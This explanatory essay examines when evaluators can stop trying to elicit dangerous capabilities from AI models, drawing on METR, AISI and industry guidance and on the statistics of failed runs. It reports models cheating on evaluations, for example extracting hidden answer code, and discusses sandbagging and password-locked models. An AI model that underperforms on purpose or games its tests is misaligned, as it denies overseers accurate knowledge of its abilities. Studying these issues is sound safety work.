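# When to stop trying to elicit a capability from an AI model

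## What is capability elicitation, and what does it mean to stop?

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do after an AI model is trained to find out the most it can do. They rewrite its instructions, give it tools, train it a little further, or let it work for longer. Much of this effort goes into dangerous-capability evaluations, which test, usually before release, whether a model could do things like break into computer networks on its own or help someone make a biological weapon. There is always another prompt to try, but evaluators have to stop at some point, and when they stop can determine which safeguards the model ships with.

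### What the evaluation is for

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks a dangerous-capability evaluation into four steps. Evaluators work out how the AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, and try to get the model to do those tasks. Finally, if the model can do them, the result triggers an action, such as holding back the release or halting further training until the developer has dealt with the risk.

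The threshold capability is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Different actions can have different thresholds. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed four such actions in an example protocol: possessing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), using the model inside the company, deploying it, and building an improved version.

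When a model fails the proxy tasks, the result triggers no further action. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes that if evaluators cannot get a model to perform well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. That inference is only as reliable as the evaluators' attempt to get the model to perform well.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

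Suppose the proxy task is to break into a practice computer network and read a protected file. The evaluator starts by giving the model a one-paragraph instruction, a command line and a budget of 2 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). It fails. She has several ways to go on:

- Prompting: she tells the model to list every possible way in before it picks one.
- Scaffolding: she writes a program around the model that feeds back the output of each command and condenses earlier work when the model's working memory fills up.
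- Fine-tuning: she trains the model briefly on worked solutions to similar exercises.
- A larger token budget: she lets it continue to 50 million tokens.

A set-up is one fixed combination of model, prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget. A run is one attempt at the task with one set-up, so ten attempts with the original instruction and budget are ten runs. A round is a further piece of elicitation work that tries a new or improved set-up, such as writing the scaffold and then running the task with it. An evaluation that ends without showing the threshold capability produces a null result. If the model did have the capability, the null result is a false negative.

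The techniques go well beyond these four. The list in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests new models, often before their release.)

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model has shown and what better elicitation would get it to do. METR (2024) measured such a gap for OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks. Inside a simple scaffold, the raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks, and the trained model solved 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had the agent draft eight actions at every step and take the one that a second model rated highest. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase that was not statistically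 significant. An evaluator who had stopped at the raw model would have reported 5% for a system that could reach about 38%. METR had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which probably widened the gap, but it also expected substantial room for improvement on its best result.

METR's GPT-4 agents levelled off by 500,000 tokens, but more recent models keep improving far beyond that point, at least on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On two longer simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that this took no particular technical skill from the operator.

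Outsiders can also close the gap cheaply, which is why it matters for safety. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, raised an agent's score on a hacking benchmark by more than 40% relative to its baseline, using eight hours on one high-end graphics processor or the equivalent. An evaluator who stops early may therefore report a level of ability that a moderately determined user will soon exceed.

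### Why success and failure count differently

One genuine success proves that the model has the capability. Any number of failures shows only that those attempts failed.

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 show that a model can have a capability and still fail most attempts to use it. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes established that the model could complete the attack, and the seven failures don't change that. If AISI had run the test only once, it would probably have seen a failure.

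The same model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the exercise. The following month, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. These successes do not prove that the April version could have done it with better elicitation, but they do show that a null result may describe current models only briefly.

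A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because many failures have other causes. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has a small fix, such as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Even a real failure may happen because nobody has had time to build the right scaffold. METR offered the classification as an informed guess and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

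A budget that is too small causes failures of the same kind. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model in its tests could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. A hundred failures at 10 million tokens would therefore have been very little evidence of whether a model could finish it with a larger budget. More generally, AISI notes that a score still rising when the evaluation ends is a lower bound.

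This holds even when a model succeeds every time. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run. The institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which is a null result for that model under those conditions.

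Successes need checking as well. A model may have memorised the solution, guessed luckily, or exploited a flaw in the test. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating, meaning out-of-scope actions, attempted it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which was easier than AISI had intended. A success is still stronger evidence than a failure, because an evaluator can read the record of a successful run and see how the model did it. She can also read the records of failed runs, as METR asks, but no record exists for the set-ups that nobody tried.

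A failed round of elicitation is good evidence that the model lacks the capability if the round would very probably have revealed it, and almost no evidence if the round had little chance of doing so. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the quality of the search, which is much harder to measure than the number of runs.

### Three ways of stopping

"We stopped testing" can describe three different decisions.

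1. The evaluator stops repeating one set-up. She has run it often enough to know how well that set-up does.
2. She stops looking for better set-ups. She judges that another round is not worth making.
3. She declares the capability absent. She asserts that the model cannot do the thing, and others may rely on that.

Deciding when to stop repeating tasks is mostly a statistical question. In METR's protocol, a hypothetical developer must be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold. If the uncertainty around the score still includes the threshold, the developer either runs all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early, or treats the model as above the threshold. The developer learns only about the set-up it tested, however many times it repeats the tasks.

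When to stop searching depends on what the evaluator could still try and the resources it would take. METR's working test is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result. When they stop, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. This declaration reflects what the evaluators know, so an honest team can make it about a model that has the capability.

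Declaring that a capability is absent is a claim about the model, and it needs its own argument. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two things that such an argument may have to cover. The first is what people could do with the model. This depends on whether the testers are more capable than the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors may well outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists, but not the whole open-source community. The second is what the model might do by itself once in use, including the possibility of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Prompting can fail to uncover sandbagging however long it goes on, so the developer has to argue either that the model is unlikely to sandbag or that further training would have removed the behaviour. Barnett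 and Thiergart make a similar distinction. They think a developer may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify one for harm the model causes autonomously.

Evaluators can sometimes reasonably conclude that a model lacks a capability. In 2024, METR suggested that a model with a "horizon" of less than one hour, meaning roughly that it can't handle tasks that take a human longer than that, was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. This threshold left enough margin to allow for quite imperfect elicitation, but it is of little use for the strongest current models. AISI puts the horizon of frontier models at about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens, although it uses a different measure and covers only narrow hacking tasks.

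A developer can be right to stop searching for a capability without having grounds to say the model lacks it. Suppose a model has failed a hacking task in all six set-ups its developer has tried. The developer has already decided to release it with stronger safeguards, because it crossed a threshold in another test that requires them. A seventh set-up might succeed, but the developer would do nothing differently if it did, so it is right to stop and spend the money elsewhere. That gives it no more reason than before to say that the model cannot hack. A year later, the company considers publishing the weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards. Somebody then has a reason to resume the search if staff recorded that they had stopped it, but probably nobody will if they recorded that the capability was absent.

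### An evaluator with numbers

The following example, including all its numbers, is invented so that every quantity can be explicit. An evaluator is testing one model for one threshold capability, which the model has not shown so far. Her only decision is whether to pay for another round of elicitation.

- p0 = 10%. This is the prior: the probability, before her work begins, that the model has the capability unseen.
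- d = 30%. This is the detection probability: the chance that one round reveals the capability if the model has it.
- c = $50,000. This is the cost of one round.
- L = $50 million. This is the loss that the developer and the public avoid if she finds the capability in time for the safeguards to go on.

We first assume that d is the same in every round and that a round never shows a capability the model lacks. Both assumptions are generous, because an evaluator usually tries her best ideas first, and the cheating that AISI found makes false successes a practical concern.

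The $50,000 cost is at least plausible. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. Running the model is often the cheap part. Help Net Security gives $168 as the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, so $50,000 would pay for almost 300 such runs. Most of the cost of a real round would probably be the time of the people who devise and build the new set-up. The other three numbers are harder to estimate. Nobody can measure p0 or d directly, and L depends on how much harm a missed capability would do. She takes all of them as given for now, and has to decide whether to pay for the first round and, if it finds nothing, whether to pay for another.

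## What do labs, institutes and regulators now say about when to stop?

Several organisations have issued guidance on elicitation, but most of it explains how to search well, not when to stop. Guidance can end a search only if the evaluator can tell when she has complied with it and someone else can check. The elicitation guidelines that METR published in March 2024 contain the clearest stopping condition among the main documents. They include an instruction to fix the top five causes of failure, which can be checked whether or not five is the right number. They also ask for a "good-faith best effort", which gives the evaluator no way to tell when she has complied, because she could always make more effort.

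### METR's exit condition

METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first. The tasks come in two sets. The evaluator can study the development set as closely as she likes and change the set-up to deal with whatever goes wrong there, but she reports the score from the test set.

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means at least some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best available scaffold. The scaffold must let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its working memory. She then looks at the remaining failures. METR describes three kinds: spurious failures, which are easily fixed, real failures, and "tradeoffs", which are easy to correct on one task, although the correction may cause trouble on others.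 For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but might make it careless on others.

The work on the development set is a loop:

1. Identify the most important causes of failure.
2. Fix every spurious failure, or patch over it, for example by correcting the run by hand or counting it as a success.
3. Train the model or improve the scaffold to remove tradeoffs and real failures, without fitting the set-up too closely to these particular tasks. Patching over them is allowed here too.
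4. Repeat until the exit condition holds.

To meet the exit condition, the evaluator must have fixed or patched over all spurious failures. She must also have either addressed all major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types of failure emerge once those five are fixed.

Suppose a model fails 30 of 40 hacking tasks in the development set. It refuses 6 on ethical grounds, gives up early on 7, loses track of its own notes on 6, misuses a scanning tool on 5, pursues hopeless lines of attack on 4, and fails the last 2 for unrelated reasons. The evaluator removes the refusals with a little fine-tuning, tells the model how much of its budget is left, rewrites the scaffold's note-keeping and repairs the tool. She also trains the model to choose better lines of attack, but this doesn't help. The model now gets further into the tasks and starts to fail in a new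 way, by crashing the machines it has broken into. She can stop because she has tried to fix five causes of failure and a new one has appeared.

This rule does end the search, and an outsider could check that she followed it. But she stops while her fixes are still helping. The new failures appeared because the earlier fixes let the model get further, and a sixth might have let it succeed. Reaching the limit of five doesn't show that further effort would be useless. METR also doesn't specify how hard she must try on each cause. Her unsuccessful training might have taken an afternoon or a month, and either would count as addressing the problem.

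On the test set, the evaluator does not try to fix the remaining real failures, but she may not count spurious ones against the model. When a failure is spurious, she can fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. The last option lets an evaluator who is short of time stop without solving the problem, as long as she accepts a higher score for the model.

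METR meant outsiders to be able to audit this process. A reviewer reads the records of the failed test runs and checks that each has a summary of what went wrong and that the evaluator had an acceptable reason for not fixing the failure, such as that it never appeared in development or that attempts to fix it there failed. METR also lists warning signs. If the score falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns some of the runs, the evaluator may be gaming the test. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator may have fitted the set-up too closely to the development set. METR also recommends trying the procedure on a model whose abilities are known, or on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

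The evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what more elicitation, scale or time would add. METR suggests testing both declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projections with what agents can eventually do. The results would show whether evaluators who follow the rule tend to stop too early.

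METR did not have such results. When it published the guidelines it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

The companion protocol discussed earlier also sets a minimum length for a single run. METR gave each task a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour needed to complete it. If a task takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, the model should get at least $1,600 worth of tokens. An evaluator can use this rule to decide when she may cut off a run, but not when she may stop looking for a better set-up.

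### METR's evaluations in 2026

METR's best-known measure is now the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR estimated it by running each model about eight times on each task, in most cases with the same scaffold. A common scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it also means METR does less of the main work of the 2024 procedure, which was adapting the set-up to each model's particular failures.

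METR (2026) applied the measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not get a figure it trusted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
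|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based both conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

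The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on evidence from outside METR's own elicitation. The post does not describe how much elicitation METR did or why it stopped. More runs with the same set-up would probably have helped little, since the estimates differ mainly in how they treat cheating.

The following month, METR (2026) reviewed how evaluators report scores. Most pick a fixed budget and report what the model achieves with it. Another common practice is to report the score once extra spending brings little improvement, which is an implicit stopping rule. METR notes that this rule is undefined for a model whose score never levels off.

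METR has also turned to evidence that depends less on finding the right prompt. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying three things inside an AI company: incidents involving the company's own models, whether its AI agents could do serious harm there without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities. A company can observe incidents and research speed without eliciting anything, but only once staff are using a model, so this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to start using that model internally.

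### The government institutes

The UK AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, check that the model has suitable tools, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. The last step could work as a stopping rule if researchers treat it as a list of known techniques to work through, but it can't cover techniques nobody has thought of yet. AISI regards the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, and a better scaffold is likely to come from those parts.

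Researchers at AISI also report negative results to one another so that nobody repeats a failed idea. The next evaluator needs to know which rounds have already failed in order to judge whether another is worthwhile, though this information doesn't establish when to stop.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published its best practices for evaluation. Its advice on elicitation is mostly about keeping data separate and keeping records. It recommends that evaluators divide their tasks into two to five for exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and about 20–30% for a final evaluation set that they don't look at until tuning is complete. It also recommends that they record every setting they tried, including the ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one.

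The split means the evaluator has to decide that her search is over before she sees the final score. Once she has opened the evaluation set, she can't go back to tuning and then report a score on the same tasks, because she would be adjusting the set-up to the questions she is about to mark. The Network offers no condition for deciding when to stop. Its closest advice is to balance the number of trials per task against the budget, which an evaluator with little money could follow by stopping early and one with a lot could follow by continuing for months. The Network acknowledges part of the problem, describing it as an open question which of its practices evaluators with few resources should put first.

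The Network also points out that elicitation doesn't always aim to find the most a model can do. An evaluator measuring how a model performs in ordinary use can reasonably stop once her set-up resembles ordinary use. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability can't stop there, because the users she worries about will try hardest to elicit it.

For detail, the Network refers readers to AISI's protocol and to the guidance document AI 800-2 from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation".

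### Matching the attacker

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a different standard, emerging among the Forum's members, which develop the most capable AI models. Under this standard, a developer decides how much elicitation is enough by asking what the relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. These adversaries range from sophisticated groups that can remove a model's safety restrictions to amateurs using common tools and jailbreaks.

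The standard of "what adversaries would realistically achieve" could end a search if the developer first wrote down a description of the attacker. Suppose it decides to worry about a criminal group with two competent programmers, $20,000 and a month. If its own team of five specialists has spent $100,000 on the same problem and found nothing, it has a reason to stop that outsiders can examine and dispute. Without the written description, the developer could claim that whatever its team happened to do meets the standard.

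Even a careful developer tests a model for only weeks, while attackers can keep working on a released model for as long as it is available and will pick up techniques that did not exist when testing stopped. The Frontier Model Forum says that elicitation techniques often evolve rapidly just after a release. It recommends leaving a buffer in the results, treating them as valid only for a limited time, or both. A developer that sets an expiry date only has to claim that nobody is likely to do much better before the next test, which is easier to defend than a claim to have found everything.

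The Frontier Model Forum also describes a way to avoid most of the search. If a new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than an older one that the developer has already judged safe without safeguards, the developer can treat the new one as safe too. This saves much work on smaller models, but it fails if the developer under-elicited the older model, because the mistake carries over to the new one. It can also mislead when the new model has an ability that the benchmarks don't capture, such as operating a computer. It offers little help with the most capable model of its time, which has no stronger predecessor.

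The Forum's members also sort failures into nearly the same groups as METR did: easily fixable problems, limitations that an attacker might overcome only in particular contexts, and fundamental constraints. The report doesn't include METR's exit condition.

### Company frameworks and the law

Many of the same companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the company gives reasons to think its elicitation is thorough enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. Two others, which bear on when to resume elicitation after stopping, are whether the company commits to a schedule of evaluations and whether it explains how it allows for later improvements such as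 fine-tuning and better scaffolds.

| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Schedule of evaluations | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% | 0% |
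| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's 90% is for an expert account of several elicitation strategies, not for saying how much of each is enough. Anthropic and Microsoft list some methods and acknowledge that testers should match realistic attackers, but Stelling and colleagues found no quantitative specifics in either framework. All the scores measure whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. Anthropic's scores appear to be based on its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

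OpenAI has the best-justified elicitation in the table but no score for its schedule. Naver has the opposite problem. It commits to evaluating every three months or whenever performance has increased sixfold, but it doesn't show that its elicitation would match an attacker's. A company needs both, because a thorough search goes out of date and repeating a shallow one doesn't improve it much. Anthropic comes closest to combining them, with a schedule based on both fixed intervals and changes in computing power. Microsoft is next, and commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months, partly to see what new fine-tuning and tools have added.

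Promises of this kind are starting to have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of general-purpose models that the EU AI Act treats as a systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

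A developer facing fines has some reason not to promise to fix the top five causes of failure, because that promise would be easy to break. If it promises only to elicit "as appropriate", a court would find it very hard to identify a breach. Stelling and colleagues found discretionary language throughout the frameworks and concluded that the documents may serve better as tools for a company's internal work than as a means for outsiders to hold it to account.

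### What developers report about particular models

Developers' accounts of their 2026 models include claims about both effort and results. When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it had put the models and their safeguards through "our most extensive evaluation period yet", with human testers and large-scale automated testing. This means that the effort grew relative to OpenAI's earlier work, but it does not show whether the effort grew as fast as the need for it. A more capable model can use larger budgets and more elaborate scaffolds, so testers may have to do more to search it as thoroughly as the last one.

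Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 contains a more definite endpoint. As METR describes it, Anthropic set the model a series of AI research tasks and compared its score on each with the score a human had reached after a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours. If the model beats the human score, that task needs no more testing. If it falls short, the testers still have to decide whether to try another set-up, and the human score gives them no basis for deciding.

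Anthropic has also published a broader Risk Report. In the February 2026 edition, it argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR had also seen non-public material from Anthropic, so readers of the published report alone had even less information.

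## How many failed runs with one set-up are enough?

Suppose an evaluator has settled on one set-up and the model keeps failing. The runs differ only by chance. The set-up's success rate, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if she repeated it forever. Each further failure lowers the highest value of p she can reasonably believe. She can stop repeating the set-up once that value is too low to matter.

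### The rule of three

If the runs are independent, one run fails with probability 1 − p, and n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the evaluator rules out any p that would have produced her n failures less than 5% of the time. The highest p that she can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives an exact upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failures and no successes is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It follows from the equation because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so −np ≈ −3 and p ≈ 3/n.

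| Runs, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, says that 29 clean trials rule out a rate of 10%, 299 rule out 1%, and 2,995 rule out 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the rate takes about ten times as many trials.

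The 95% means that if p were 26%, ten straight failures would happen only one time in 20. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 26%, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. The bound assumes that she chose n before she began.

Doctors faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because small trials often end with no serious side effects. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion in 1983. They stressed that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

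### A model that succeeds three times in ten

A short series of runs can easily miss a capability. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones. If its true success rate was 30%, a single attempt would fail 70% of the time, three attempts would all fail about 34% of the time, and five would all fail about 17% of the time. An evaluator would need nine attempts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%.

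The 30% estimate is uncertain, since the exact 95% interval for three successes in ten runs is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were near 7%, all ten attempts would fail about half the time, and AISI could easily have reported that no model had completed the attack.

Evaluators also tend to make the fewest runs with the largest budgets, because those runs cost the most. AISI gave the older Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens on The Last Ones, but only five of up to 100 million. Success is more likely with the larger budget, but even if all five of those runs failed, the true success rate could still be 45%.

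The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version never completed, but the difference could be due to chance. Suppose the earlier version also had ten attempts, as it did on The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally able and had three successes between them, the newer version would get all three about one time in ten. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It is probably better, but ten runs on each test can't establish that.

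A count of successes also leaves out much of what happens in a run. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A model that fails at step 30 is much closer to the threshold capability than one that fails at step 2, but the rule of three counts both as failures.

### Attackers who try more than once

How low the success rate needs to be depends on how often an attacker can try. After n failed runs, the evaluator's upper bound on the success rate is the rate at which all n runs would fail 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes n attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Ten failed runs therefore can't rule out a model that would almost certainly give an attacker at least one success in ten tries.

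If the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with ten tries has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, she has to bring the bound on p down to about 1.05%, which takes 285 clean runs. She needs roughly 3 × m / r clean runs, where m is the number of tries the attacker can make and r is the risk she will accept. For the same case, this formula gives 300, which is slightly high.

Few evaluators can run a long task hundreds of times, so some divide the task into milestones. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided a task called "Implement paper" into four milestones and ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all forty runs, and Phuong and colleagues calculated that a complete attempt would succeed less than once in 2,700 times.

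Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what the same forty failures imply about a whole campaign, in which an agent tries again and again. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt. The answer depends on what a failure costs the agent:

- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the forty failures support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts.
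- If it keeps every milestone that it has passed, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts.

Both claims hold at 97.5% confidence. The gap arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that saves it needs only four in total. If each milestone has a small success rate p and the campaign has B attempts, the chance of finishing is about B × p^4 without saved progress and (B × p)^4 / 24 with it. The second formula grows with the fourth power of B, so a long campaign helps much more when the agent can save its work, as most real attackers would allow.

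Milestones greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each of the four milestones, and multiplying those four rates gives about 0.006%. An evaluator would need roughly 60,000 runs of the whole task, all of them failures, to support a figure that low directly.

But she may multiply the rates only if success at one milestone doesn't make success at the next more likely than her tests suggest. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose the agent finds the right approach in a fraction r of campaigns and then passes every milestone, but otherwise passes none. It completes a two-milestone task with probability r, while multiplying the rates gives r². At r = 5%, the real probability is 20 times the calculated one. The method also assumes, without testing it, that the prepared states are at least as favourable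 as those an agent reaches by itself. Such assumptions are some cause for concern, because Højmark and colleagues found in 2024 that milestone methods can understate how often an agent completes a whole task.

### The evidence in a clean result

An upper bound on the success rate does not by itself determine how much the evaluator should change her mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to work this out. The paper, a preprint by a single researcher at APIsec Research Labs, is about benchmarks of harmful requests, but the calculation applies to any repeated test that a model either passes or fails.

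Kaur compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at an unsafe rate, p_u, or at an acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of seeing no harm in n trials if the unsafe rate is true, divided by the same probability if the acceptable rate is true:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence of safety. The evaluator multiplies her prior odds by the ratio. Suppose she starts with a 10% belief that the model has the unsafe rate, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then sees 520 clean responses. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and her belief falls to 0.8%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and her belief falls only to 7.9%. The same record is weak evidence against the rarer harm because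 a model with the unsafe rate would often produce a clean record too.

Kaur calls that chance the false-certification probability. It is (1 − p)^n again, now calculated for an assumed true rate:

| True rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
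| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is more than enough to detect a harm that occurs once in 100 trials. It would miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials about four times in five. Kaur assumed the harm rates because published estimates are sparse, so the table shows an evaluator the consequences of a given rate but doesn't help her decide which row her model belongs in. How small the ratio must be before she can rely on a clean result depends on how serious each of the two possible errors would be.

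Kaur also finds that above a certain rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. This is compatible with the principle that one genuine success outweighs any number of failures, because Kaur is asking which of two rates is true, and one harmful response in 520 trials is fewer than a 1% rate would normally produce. The principle concerns whether the model can produce the output under any elicitation. On that question, Kaur agrees that a reproduced success is strong evidence and that a clean result is almost none, however many trials it contains.

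Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an event's true probability is far below 1/n, n ordinary samples will almost always contain no instances of it. An evaluator therefore can't distinguish one chance in ten billion from something vastly smaller. They tested alternatives on very small language models, where the rare event was a particular next token with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The most successful was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the event more likely, samples from those, and corrects the estimate for having done so. It beat ordinary sampling with a budget of about 65,000 model calls. However, Wu and Hilton point out that it probably fails when inputs that trigger the event are hard to find, and finding such inputs was the evaluator's original difficulty.

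### What counts as one run

All of these calculations need an accurate value of n, which is easy to inflate. Suppose an expert sends a model 520 messages to try to get a dangerous answer, choosing each message based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial. The messages are neither independent nor alike, and if the expert starts with a mistaken idea about the model, it may spoil all of them. A second trial requires repeating the campaign from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. If the campaign fails, counting it as 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate, while counting it as one gives 95%.

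Likewise, an AI agent that takes thousands of steps in a simulated network has made one run, however many tokens it used. Ten runs, each from a fresh start, are ten trials of that set-up.

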